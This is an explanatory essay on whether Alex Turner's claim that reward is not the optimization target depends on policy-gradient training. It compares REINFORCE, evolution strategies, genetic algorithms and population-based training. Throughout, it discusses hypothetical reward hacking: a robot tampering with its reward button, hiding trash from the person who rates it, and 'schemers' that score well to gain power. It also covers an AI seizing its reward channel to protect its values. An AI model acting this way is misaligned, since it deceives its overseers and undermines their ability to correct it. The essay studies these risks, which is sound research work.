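# Does "reward is not the optimization target" depend on how policy gradients work?

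## The claim and the training methods it concerns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that it tends to score higher in future. Researchers have used it to teach programs to play Atari games and simulated bodies to walk, and it is now an important step in training large language models. In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that systems trained this way will not, by default, end up wanting reward. He later limited the essay to one family of training methods, called policy gradients. People disagree about whether the conclusion holds only for those methods.

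Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, illustrates the dispute with a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the bin. Each press delivers reward. After long training, the robot tidies well and has also worked out that the button produces the reward. The dispute is over whether the robot now wants the trash put away or the button pressed. Its good behaviour during training fits either answer, because the two always went together. Turner's answer is that it wants the trash put away.

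Now suppose that nobody reinforced the robot's individual moves. Instead, engineers built a thousand robots with slightly different control networks, let each one work for a day, and counted its button presses. Based only on these counts, they scrapped the low scorers, copied the high scorers with small random changes, and repeated the process for several hundred generations. The selection argument infers from "training favours policies with high return" that "the trained policy aims at reward". Applied here, it concludes that robots bred for button presses will care about button presses. Turner considered and rejected this argument for reinforcement learning in general, but it is most intuitive in the case of breeding.

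A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as a mapping from perceived states to actions, which can be as simple as a lookup table or can involve a search. Here the policy is a neural network, which uses a long list of adjustable numbers (its parameters) to turn what the system observes into an action. An inner learner is a learning or planning procedure that a network may acquire during training and run while its parameters stay fixed.

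Reward is the number the training process assigns at a single step. An episode is one self-contained run, such as a game or a trip through a maze, and the return is the total reward over the episode. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the textbook, a robot collects empty soda cans. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. If it collects five cans and needs one rescue in an episode, the return is 2.

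Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximize its total reward, a description that Turner objects to. They also define the computation of reward as external to the agent, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. That condition isn't met if the robot can reach the button that determines its reward.

### One training round of each method

After a reward arrives, a training method has to settle which actions or parameters to strengthen. This is credit assignment.

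**REINFORCE** is the simplest policy gradient method. Policy gradient methods make sampled actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gave REINFORCE its name. The policy outputs a probability for each possible action, and the program samples an action from those probabilities. This sampling is the only source of exploration.

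```
repeat:
    run one episode, drawing each action from the policy's probabilities
    score = return of the episode, minus a baseline
    for each action taken:
        adjust the parameters so that this action becomes
            more likely in that situation if the score is positive,
            less likely if it is negative
```

The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the form of the update: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor sets the size of the step. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, such as a running average of past rewards. The characteristic eligibility of a parameter measures how a small change in it would have affected the probability of the action the policy took.

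Suppose the robot wandered round the sofa, saw a can, gripped it and dropped it in the bin, and the person pressed the button. If the reward is above the baseline, all of those actions become a little more likely in similar situations. That includes the unnecessary trip round the sofa, which only further episodes can correct. In the episodic version that Williams describes, the reward is a single number given at the end of the episode, and the update uses that number for every step. Evolutionary methods are therefore not the only ones that judge a whole episode by its total reward.

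*ESSAM* (2026) describes PPO and GRPO as the mainstream policy-gradient methods for language models. The "action" in these methods is the choice of the next piece of text. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), GRPO draws a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one relative to the rest of the group, and clips the update to discourage large changes to the probabilities in one round.

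**Evolution strategies (ES)** add noise to the parameters. The version most relevant to this debate is from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017).

```
repeat:
    draw n random noise vectors, each as long as the parameter list
    for each noise vector:
        make a copy of the policy with that noise added
        score = return of the copy over an episode
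    average the noise vectors, weighting each by its score
    move the original parameters a small step along that average
```

Evolution strategies (ES) uses only the total reward from each episode, not the individual actions or rewards within it. The summary that accompanied OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the task as finding the best values for a million numbers (the parameters), given one number (the total reward) for each set of values tried. OpenAI called ordinary reinforcement learning "guess and check" on actions and ES "guess and check" on parameters. Because the noise is in the parameters, each noisy copy can be deterministic. One robot always goes left at the sofa and another always goes right, and the update moves the shared parameters towards those of whichever robot earned more presses.

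The name "evolution strategies" (ES) is misleading. The program discards the noisy copies after scoring them and continues with a single central set of parameters, so the copies have no descendants. OpenAI said that ES has very little to do with biological evolution and is better thought of as black-box optimization. ES is close enough to REINFORCE to be described as REINFORCE with whole parameter lists as actions, but we need the formulas to tell whether the two follow the same gradient.

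ES is also used beyond Atari games. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies it to all the parameters of large language models. The program adds noise layer by layer, scores the altered model, and removes the noise. After enough trials, it shifts every layer towards the noise that scored well. Comparing policy gradients with their alternatives therefore means comparing methods that people now use on the same kind of model.

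**Genetic algorithms (GA).** This is the bred robot. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, deliberately used a very simple one.

```
start with a population of randomly initialised policies
repeat:
    score every policy by its return
    keep the T best as parents
    fill the next generation: pick a parent at random, copy it, add noise
    carry the best policy over unchanged
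```

For Atari, Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that produced a thousand offspring per generation from the previous generation's 20 best policies. Because scores are noisy, they tested the top ten candidates on 30 more episodes each and copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. Unlike many genetic algorithms, theirs did not mix the parameters of two parents. The networks had over four million parameters, and across 13 games the algorithm performed roughly as well as a policy-gradient method, a Q-learning method (one that learns to estimate the future reward from each action) and evolution strategies (ES). Such and colleagues class ES as gradient-based because it approximates a gradient from noisy samples, so they count only the genetic algorithm as gradient-free.

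Under this procedure, the size of a policy's score stops mattering once the policy has made the cut. All the parents have an equal chance of being copied, so a robot that jammed the button and collected ten thousand presses gets no more offspring on average than one that barely made the top 20, apart from its chance of being carried over unaltered as the champion. (Salimans and colleagues get a similar effect in ES by replacing returns with ranks.) Selection also keeps a policy as a whole. Sutton and Barto criticise this using the example of tic-tac-toe, where an evolutionary method credits all of a winning player's behaviour, including moves that never came up in the game. Similarly, a high-scoring robot passes on whatever it would do if it found the button unguarded, even if no robot in the population ever found it unguarded. Policy gradients can also alter behaviour in situations the system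 has not met, because they change shared parameters, but the change at least starts from particular actions that the system took.

**Population-based training (PBT).** *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that combines gradient training with selection. Several learners train in parallel by ordinary gradient steps, and the weak ones are periodically overwritten.

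```
for each learner, in parallel, repeat:
    train for a while by gradient steps
    measure performance, for example average return
    if it lags behind the population:
        copy the parameters and settings of a better learner
        change the copied settings at random
```

The settings are hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which govern how the gradient training runs. PBT randomly changes these, not the network's parameters, so its selection step chooses among policies that gradient steps have already shaped. Jaderberg and colleagues also allow selection to use a different measure from the gradient steps, although the two should be correlated. For example, an engineer could train the robots on button presses and decide which to copy by weighing the bins at night. If the training rule affects what a robot ends up wanting, PBT is an awkward case, because it uses two rules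 at once and they can favour different behaviour.

### What counts as seeking reward

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers "reward but no task completion" to "task completion but no reward". In his example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. The robot's options are a press with the trash still on the floor, or a clean floor and no press. The definition is about choices, and does not require the agent to represent reward internally or search for ways of getting it. Reward-seeking is the behaviour of an agent that fits this definition.

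Specification gaming is scoring well through an unintended solution to the task, whatever the motive. For example, the robot might tip out the bin while nobody is watching and put the same trash away again. Reward tampering is changing the mechanism that computes the reward, or the information that mechanism receives. The robot might tape the button down, or hold a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera the person is watching through. People often call all of these "reward hacking", which causes much of the confusion about Turner's claim, because a robot can do any of them without preferring reward to the task.

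A robot that games the task may have no concept of a button, only a well-practised routine of tipping out a bin and refilling it. A robot that tampers with the button may not be seeking reward either. Turner considers an agent that bumps the button by accident early in training, after which credit assignment makes the bump more likely, which could leave only a habit. A cleverer robot might seize the button deliberately. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote that an AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. He counts this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking. Meanwhile, a robot that puts trash away impeccably for years may be doing it only for the button presses.

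So watching a trained system in its usual surroundings tells us little about what it is pursuing. We have to separate the task from the reward and see which the system follows, in more than one test. The robot with the accidental habit would choose the button over the trash, so in a single trial it would look like a reward optimizer. If we then moved the reward from the button to a lever, and told or showed the robot that we had, it would keep pressing the button out of habit, while a real reward optimizer would go for the lever. Turner's word "reliably" therefore has to mean across variations like these, and it is not obvious how many it should cover.

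The definition is also loose because it describes what agents choose, while Turner wants to use it to make a claim about what they value. An agent with a broad enough set of reward-getting habits would satisfy the definition without valuing reward in any ordinary sense. This matters less for safety than it may seem, since such an agent could still seize the button, but it matters a good deal when someone offers an experiment as proof that a system "wants" reward.

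### The 2022 claim and its later limits

Turner makes two claims in saying that reward is not the optimization target. The first is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to "intrinsically and primarily" value their reward signal. The second is that a reward function, unlike a utility function, does not rank outcomes by how good they are. Rewarding an agent for putting trash in the bin, for example, serves to change its network, not to record how good it is for the trash to be there. Someone could accept the second claim and still expect trained agents to pursue reward. The comparison of training methods concerns the prediction.

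The prediction is weaker than the title suggests. The word "primarily" leaves room for agents that care about reward somewhat, and Turner expects generally intelligent ones to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward". He thinks some people care about reward for its own sake. He also grants that most people, offered either pizza with no pleasure or pleasure with no pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. Read literally, his own definition seems to make this count against his claim. Turner interprets it as a sign of a weak motive to seek pleasure, and adds that he does not know how pleasure relates to the reward signal in the brain.

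The distinction behind the prediction is older than the essay. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separated the base objective, which training uses to select a system, from the mesa-objective, which the system itself pursues if it has learned to run its own search. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, and it may learn to go for doors or for red things.

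Turner added an argument, based on how reward changes a network during training, that the system is unlikely to end up pursuing reward in particular. The choice of training method matters to this argument. He has revised that part of the essay twice.

On 15 November 2022, Turner corrected his description of how reward works in policy-gradient training. He had originally written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He now wrote that this is not true in general, and revised the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and so shapes the agent's cognition. On 18 September 2023, he added a note near the top limiting the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Model-free methods do not use a model of the environment to plan ahead.

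The note gives no reason, and it does not say that the prediction fails elsewhere. Further down, the essay still includes Turner's view that the choice of algorithm might matter for the prediction about what agents value. He had started with model-free methods and then looked at a few model-based set-ups. He thought the key lessons carried over to the general case, although the set-up would strongly affect which values developed. He also allowed that there might be a reinforcement learning algorithm that produces reward optimizers. For the point about utility functions, he thought the algorithm should not matter, provided that it uses reward to compute local updates. A genetic algorithm does not clearly meet this condition, because it uses the return to decide which policies to copy and then changes them at random.

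## The argument from how policy gradients update a network

Turner bases his prediction on an account he developed with Pope of how reward changes a network. Reward can affect the network only through the updates it causes, and an update strengthens whatever was active in the network when the reward came. Early in training, the activity in the robot's network relates to trash and bins, not reward, so its first motives are about trash. By the time the robot works out what the button does, it already has those motives, and later updates build on them.

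### Reward as a multiplier

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the ordinary word makes people imagine something the agent would enjoy. In plain policy-gradient training the robot doesn't even receive the reward. Its network takes in camera images and puts out actions. The button press goes to the training program, which uses it to work out how far to move the parameters. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a page of proofs for people learning the subject, gives the average update as:

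```
E [  Σ_t  ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · R(τ)  ]
```

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the policy's probability of taking action a_t in situation s_t, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. R(τ) is the return of the episode τ. The sum runs over the steps of the episode, and E is the average over many episodes. The return appears only as a multiplier, so a return of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a return of 1 would, in the same direction, and a negative return moves them the opposite way.

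OpenAI also proves that, on average, an action gets no credit for rewards that came before it. The proof splits the return into its individual rewards and pairs each one with each action. If the reward came first, it was already settled when the policy chose the action, so it scales the update by the same number whichever action the policy chose. Because the probabilities add up to one, making one action more likely makes the others less likely, and these updates cancel out on average. If the robot bins a can and bumps into the sofa two steps later, the reward for binning the can may strengthen the bump in a single episode, but this effect averages out over many episodes.

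This premise is hard to dispute, at least when engineers don't feed the reward back to the network as an input, but it proves less than it might seem to. The formula doesn't put a concept of reward into the network, but the network could still learn one, just as robots learn about cans without the formula supplying that concept. Seeing reward as a multiplier rules out the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers by definition, but we still need to know which concepts and motives the updates build.

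### What an update strengthens

Turner originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. From this he drew the strong conclusion that agents that don't think about reward before they get it will not become reward optimizers, because there would be no thoughts about reward for credit assignment to reinforce. He has since withdrawn both statements. The correction of November 2022 addressed the first.

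A small example shows how the original statement can fail. Suppose the robot's decision to grip a can depends on two signals inside its network. One is on when the robot sees a can, and the other is on when it expects a button press. Each signal has a weight, and the logistic function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability:

```
p(grip) = σ( w1 · can + w2 · press )
update to each weight = step size × score × (1 − p) × its signal
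```

Let w1 be 1 and w2 be 0, with both signals on. The robot then grips with probability 0.73, and only the can influences that decision. If it grips and the score is 1, a step size of 0.1 raises both weights by 0.027. The update has created a link from expecting a press to gripping, although no such link helped earn the reward. If the "press" signal had been off, its weight wouldn't have changed.

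So the robot has to be representing the press when the reward comes, but it doesn't have to be acting on that representation. (Real networks are messier, because updates also change what the signals respond to.)

Turner now says instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He now accepts that credit assignment could link the prediction that pizza will be rewarding to the routine for buying it, creating a new motive, but he considers this only one of many ways an agent's values could develop. He thinks an agent would most directly become a reward optimizer if it already made decisions for the sake of reward and updates generalized the habit. He also thinks his original description was often roughly accurate.

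The argument no longer works in its strongest form, which ruled out reward-seeking in an agent that had never acted on thoughts of reward. It can still be made as an argument about likelihood, but it then needs an extra premise. The new statement is about behaviour, such as gripping becoming more likely when a can is in view. A robot that wants the trash put away and a robot that wants the button pressed would both grip the can. To argue that training is more likely to produce the first robot, Turner has to claim that updates strengthen some internal routes to the same behaviour more easily than others.

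He does make this claim in a footnote. Updates depend on the weights the network already has, and he thinks it is easier to change a network along the lines of its existing concepts. For example, if you already run from wolves and a bear frightens you, an update can make you run from large furry animals in general. He cites as support work on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel seems to adapt during training, so that a network learns faster when new behaviour resembles what it has already learned. The argument now depends on this empirical claim about neural networks much more than on the formula for policy gradients.

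### Why the task would come first

If updates favour existing concepts, it matters a great deal which concepts come first. Turner imagines an objector who asks why a young agent wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward", act on that thought, and have it reinforced. He replies by asking why a robot working in a blue room wouldn't think that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, and end up caring about blue walls. He sees no reason to single out either thought.

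This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but the two cases differ because the wall is blue whatever the robot does, while the press comes only after the trash is in the bin. A concept of the press is therefore useful to a network that learns to predict the effects of its actions, and a concept of the wall's colour is of little use. So the blue room example shows that there is no special reason to expect thoughts of reward to come first, but not that they will stay rare for long.

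Turner adds that even if somebody buys pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, they are also thinking about the shop and the food. Credit assignment would strengthen some of those thoughts too, so the result would not be a pure reward optimizer. He isn't certain that it makes sense to describe gradient updates in terms of thoughts, but says he has no other concepts to reason with.

On this argument, the early motives also persist even after the robot learns about reward. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner gives the example of an agent that habitually grabs and licks any lollipop in front of it. Because the agent already takes the rewarded action, an update has little to improve, and another motive that would produce the same action gets almost no reinforcement. He calls this gradient starvation. The factor (1 − p) in the example above has this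 effect. When the robot gripped with probability 0.73, the weight on the expected press went up by 0.027. If the robot had already learned to grip with probability 0.99, the same reward would have added only 0.001.

A lack of updates protects the early motives only where they already earn nearly all the available reward. If the person sometimes presses the button for a bin that only looks full, wanting the press would earn more than wanting the trash put away, and updates could still strengthen the desire for the press. Turner responds that a policy gradient increases the probability of actions that have been rewarded so far, and doesn't automatically find an action that would earn more.

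Pope made this point most sharply in reply to a story by Wei Dai, in which engineers give the agent its reward as an input. A curious agent would notice the number and that its own behaviour affects it, and would eventually wonder whether to try to increase it. If it decided not to, Wei Dai thought, training would push it towards the opposite answer, because an agent that answered "good idea" would collect more reward. Pope replied that the algorithm "is not that clever", and that if the agent never tries the other answer, there is no gradient in that direction. He allowed that some other training method might look ahead in this way, but said that policy gradients don't.

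A commenter called Vaniver wasn't convinced, arguing that if a network has an internal setting for how hard it tries to get reward, the gradient will presumably turn that setting up. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, defended a version of Pope's point, that an action the agent has never tried can become more likely only as a side effect of generalizing from other actions. But he also noted that getting agents to explore enough is a major aim of these algorithms. Vaniver suspected that one serious attempt to get more reward would be enough to make the agent keep seeking it.

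I think the two-signal example settles part of this. — no further argument is needed for a setting that is already active.

Such a setting behaves like the weight on the expected press. The update increases it if it is on when the reward comes, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Turner mostly accepts this. He doubts that a freshly initialised network would contain a motive for reward, but expects that if it did, the motive would be reinforced until it had substantial influence. He says he is very uncertain about this case.

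### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest possible return. If pressing the button yields a higher return than tidying, the best policy is to press the button, so the theorems seem to show that enough training must produce a button-presser.

Turner answers with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from the values of neighbouring states. Suppose an enormous reward lies twenty steps from the robot. After the first sweep through the table, the states next to the reward have a high value. After twenty sweeps the robot's state does too, and the robot sets off. In Turner's version the reward is cocaine on the other side of the world, and if the theorems described real learners, your learning algorithm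 could make you travel there and become an addict.

A real agent can't explore as thoroughly as the theorems require, because trying every action at least once would quickly kill it. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to realistic agents "even in spirit".

Turner is right that there is no guarantee, but we can conclude little from that about a button on the wall beside the bin, which a robot could easily press by accident. He advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can understand what pressing it would do, since he expects that a robot that understood would leave the button alone to protect its values. This may be good advice, but in giving it he concedes that the prediction depends on what the robot happens to try.

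Training can miss the optimum even with unlimited exploration. Turner gives an example in which a language model chooses between the words "wedding", with a reward of 1, and "party", with a reward of 0.5. An ordinary policy gradient compares each reward with the average, so the reward for "wedding" stays above average and the word's probability climbs towards one. Turner's variant instead compares each reward with the value already recorded for the same word. The first "wedding" adds 1 to the model's preference for that word, and the first "party" adds 0.5. After that, each reward equals its recorded value, so the updates stop. A model that began with no preference ends up choosing "wedding" about 62% of the time.

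The update rule can therefore determine whether training maximizes reward, even in a tiny problem. But here the ordinary policy gradient, the kind of method Turner limited his essay to, is the one that moves toward the maximum.

### Turner's own view of other algorithms

Turner thinks his point about reward as a source of local updates also applies to the loss signals that train a network to predict text. He allows that the choice of algorithm might affect what an agent comes to value, which is a separate matter.

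He names several things that could affect an agent's values, and the update rule isn't prominent among them. One is the range of tasks. If the same agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, thoughts about reward could be useful in both, while the skills specific to each task are strengthened only some of the time. He adds that such training selects just as hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Another is how much of the system's computation comes from search while it runs, which he suggests is probably the key factor for model-based methods. He expects AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans for the most reward, to optimize reward, but he doesn't expect this of a tree search that relies on a neural network to evaluate positions.

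This makes the limit he added in 2023 harder to interpret. He might think the conclusion stops holding beyond that limit, or he might only have worked out the argument within it. His remarks on other algorithms fit the second reading better.

### Language models already know about reward

By 2025, Turner had dropped the argument from early training. He had reasoned that a motive for reward would have to form early to become the main one, and that a system would have no concept of reward that early. But a language model has already learned concepts of reward, and of AIs that pursue it, from an enormous amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner writes that he hadn't understood this in 2022, when he was most comfortable thinking about a robot that people train by pressing a reward button. He did say at the time that he hadn't analysed pretraining.

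In the two-signal example, this means that the "press" signal can be on from the start of reinforcement learning. Training then only needs to strengthen the link between an existing concept of reward and action. A model can still have that concept and never use it while fixing a bug, and Turner says that the question is empirical. But the premise that thoughts of the task must come first no longer holds for these systems, whichever algorithm trains them afterwards.

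In a follow-up essay, Turner says he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the head start from pretraining, he worries that models have learned a stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act it out once they think of themselves as smart AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritize reward on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to.

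He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. Somebody would have to publish a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major lab or a credible replication about a system that meets these conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
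- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from fine-tuning on demonstrations of it.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Unintended ways of completing the task don't count.

A second, stricter test checks whether the stereotype caused the behaviour. In addition to meeting all the requirements above, researchers must replicate the behaviour in a model that has never read about AI, show that it persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of misbehaving AI, or give a credible analysis that traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

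The 70% threshold makes "reliably" precise, which the 2022 definition did not. But the third condition is narrower than that definition. A model that always chose the reward over the task, but never interfered with how the reward was computed, would not count against Turner's prediction, even though he says that reward optimization includes such cases. He also says that nobody knows how to test for them reliably. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is optimizing reward, since "to get higher reward" may be loose language for doing well.

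The conditions also don't mention policy gradients, although in the same essay Turner describes his original claim as one about "(policy-gradient) RL". It is unclear whether a reward optimizer produced by a genetic algorithm would count.

### Which premises need policy gradients

In the table, a local update is a small change to an existing network in a direction that depends on the reward. Policy gradients and evolution strategies both make such updates, but genetic algorithms, which change policies at random, do not.

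| Premise | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward affects the policy only through the training procedure | Independent of the method | It fails under any method if engineers also give the network its reward as an input |
| Reward makes the actions that preceded it more likely in similar situations | Specific to policy gradients | Evolution strategies credit noise in the parameters, and genetic algorithms credit whole policies |
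| The network has concepts of the task before it has a concept of reward | Independent of the method | It depends on the starting network, and is false for pretrained language models |
| Later changes build on the motives that formed first | Shared by any method of local updates | Each update starts from the current parameters; a genetic algorithm also inherits from parents, but can discard a whole line of policies at once |
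| Training cannot directly reinforce what the system never tries | Independent of the method | It holds for any method that learns only from trials, although methods differ in what they try |
| Convergence theorems guarantee nothing about realistic agents | Independent of the method | No realistic agent can explore thoroughly enough |
| An agent that understands the button avoids it to protect its values | Shared by any method of local updates | Pressing the button has to lead to an update that would change those values |

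## The argument that high-return policies win under any algorithm

Turner's argument is based on how reward affects each update, whereas the selection argument is based only on which motive would earn more reward, whatever the training method.

### Why aiming at reward might pay

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a version of this argument in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything. But he thinks that once a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he usually expects gradient descent to select that policy over time.

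Caring about the press helps a robot only if it has some idea what makes the person press. If it knows that the person glances at the floor but never looks under the sofa, it can save time by pushing the trash under there. A robot that wants the trash put away may know this too, but it has no use for it.

Christiano also raised the example of GPT-3, an early large language model. It can't have been thinking about what words mean at the start of training, yet Turner presumably wasn't surprised that training got it to do so. Christiano asked why training couldn't create thoughts about reward in the same way. Turner replied that text prediction, unlike reinforcement learning, gives a network an exact direction towards the desired output. He also thought that updates build the features a rewarded decision depends on. An agent that earns reward for leaving a maze has to tell exits from walls,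 so training should build features for the layout of the maze. The agent doesn't need to know about the place in a computer's memory that holds its reward.

This is a good answer for the maze. But in the room with the sofa, the best decision depends on what the person will reward, so by Turner's own reasoning, training should build features for that.

### How often reward and task come apart

Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration would teach a system to want the task instead of the reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, arguing that if reward and task go together in the first examples an agent meets, the agent might come to want either or both. An agent that came to want the task and was smart enough to understand its own training could then avoid situations where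 one occurs without the other, much as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs.

Turner gave a similar example. Training has rewarded an agent for getting raspberries, worth 1 each, and a maze now contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it can refuse to enter the maze. The commenter jacob_cannell found this combination of abilities bizarre. He argued that an agent that can predict the update can also predict the reward, and he expected it to go for the blueberry. Turner answered that people noticed the pull of vices long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain, but he wasn't sure when an agent would be able to do the same.

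Lukas Finnveden, also commenting on the essay, thought that Byrnes's story depended on the kind of gaps between reward and task. It seemed plausible to him if the two match almost perfectly except in extreme cases, such as an AI seizing control of its reward, but less plausible if there are always small gaps. An AI that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. It can't avoid gaps like these, because they are part of its ordinary work. Byrnes accepted the point "other things equal", but said that other things might not be equal. For example, regularization, which penalizes network features such as large parameters, could favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

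Finnveden's version is harder to dismiss than stories about a robot grabbing the button, because it requires only a person whose judgement is slightly flawed and applies even if the robot never touches the button.

### What else return selects for

Turner's general answer is that selection for reward is also selection for whatever goes along with reward. In his example, an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selection for reward is then equally selection for reaching the goal, and for reaching red objects. (He also cites natural selection, which favoured genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it.)

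We can try this with the robot and a red bin. Suppose three robots differ only in what they want. All of them know how the room works, and each earns a return of 1 if the person presses the button and 0 otherwise.

| Situation | Wants the press | Wants the trash put away | Wants to fill red containers | What return can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bin is red, and the person presses only if the trash is in it | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
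| The bin is blue, and a red bucket stands beside it | 1 | 1 | 0 | Red containers from the other two motives |
| There is too much trash to bin in time, and the person checks only the visible floor | 1 | 0 | 0 | The press from the other two motives |
| Training is over, and the button is within reach | No score | No score | No score | Nothing, because no update follows |

With an ordinary red bin, Turner is right. All three robots earn the same return, so return alone gives no basis for choosing among them. This can also happen in real training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

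More varied training removes some of these alternatives. A few rooms with blue bins are enough to put the robot that pursues red containers at a disadvantage. But varying the bins' colour can't distinguish a robot that aims for the press from one that aims to put the trash away, unless the person sometimes presses when the trash isn't away or fails to press when it is.

Now suppose that 2% of episodes have too much trash, and the rest have an ordinary red bin. The robot that wants the press averages 1.00, and the other two average 0.98. A genetic algorithm could easily miss this difference in any one generation. If it tested each robot on 30 episodes, as Such and colleagues did with their ten best networks, a robot would have only a 45% chance of encountering any episodes with too much trash. A steady 2% difference would matter much more over many generations, or over the hundreds of thousands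 of episodes in a long policy-gradient run. So Finnveden is right that selection can act on small gaps.

It is less clear what the selected robot wants. A robot could want the trash put away and also have a habit of pushing it under the sofa when time is short. That robot would also average a return of 1.00. Selecting for high return therefore rules out the honest robot, but it doesn't show that the robot selected instead wants the press.

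### A parameter for wanting reward

Pope had objected to Wei Dai's story of the curious agent, arguing that policy gradients don't look ahead. Vaniver (Matthew Gray) replied with a mathematical example in which one parameter, θ0, sets how hard the policy tries to get reward, and all the others store what it knows about the world and how it makes decisions. He thought the gradient would obviously point towards trying harder.

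The gradient on θ0 is:

```
average over situations s of   Σ_a  (∂π(a|s) / ∂θ0) · Q(s, a)
```

Here ∂π(a|s)/∂θ0 is how much a small rise in θ0 changes the probability of action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the average return that follows the action. The sum is positive only if trying harder for reward shifts the policy towards actions that earn more. If the robot already puts the trash in the red bin every time, a rise in θ0 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. In the room with too much trash, a rise in θ0 could make the robot more likely to use the sofa, which would give a positive gradient. Pope's objection still applies if the robot never tries the sofa.

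Turner replied that Vaniver was assuming the network already contains such a parameter, and that gradient starvation hasn't weakened the updates to it. Vaniver accepted this as a reason for doubt, but thought it depended much more on circumstances. He expected that somebody could design a training schedule that encouraged caring about reward, and that somebody would try, hoping to build a system that does well in new environments at the first attempt.

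Vaniver thought it was bad enough that some people become addicted to heroin. But Turner thought the variation between people suggested that a fairly small amount of selection could make the tendency negligible, if we knew what we were doing.

Finnveden's gaps are the reward that a policy with simpler motives fails to earn. Training could close these gaps with a collection of narrow habits, like the one with the sofa, or with a general concern for reward. If both end up earning the same return, we need some reason other than return to expect one rather than the other.

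### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model makes this argument explicit. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes it as a model of "cognitive patterns", the processes inside a system that drive what it does. The model is about which patterns lead to actions during training that cause those same patterns to survive into the deployed system. It applies to selection processes in general, including reinforcement learning.

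Three kinds of pattern can do equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely connected to it, such as influence over how the deployed system behaves.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal, and score well in training because surviving it will give them power to pursue that goal.
- Kludges combine narrower motives that happen to suit the training tasks, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program or flattering the user.

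At their best, all of these produce the same behaviour in training, including cheating whenever that raises the score. The model is therefore consistent with much of Turner's answer about correlates. It predicts that strong selection will produce behaviour that scores well, but not that a desire for reward will motivate that behaviour.

*Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests two considerations that might settle the matter. A single goal that applies everywhere could have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations. A schemer also needs extra reasoning to connect its real goal to scoring well, and that reasoning might weaken if training never requires it. Both arguments are about how networks learn, so we can't resolve them from the scores alone.

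For Redwood Research, what counts as "scoring well" depends on the training algorithm. A basic policy gradient strengthens each action according to the return that follows it, so in principle it can favour a motive to increase that return over a motive to increase the return of the whole episode. With a single reward at the end, which is standard for language models, both motives lead to the same behaviour. GRPO scores each answer relative to the rest of its group, so it would favour an answer that sabotaged the others' rewards. A genetic algorithm that keeps the top 20 robots would create the same incentive if the robots shared a room.

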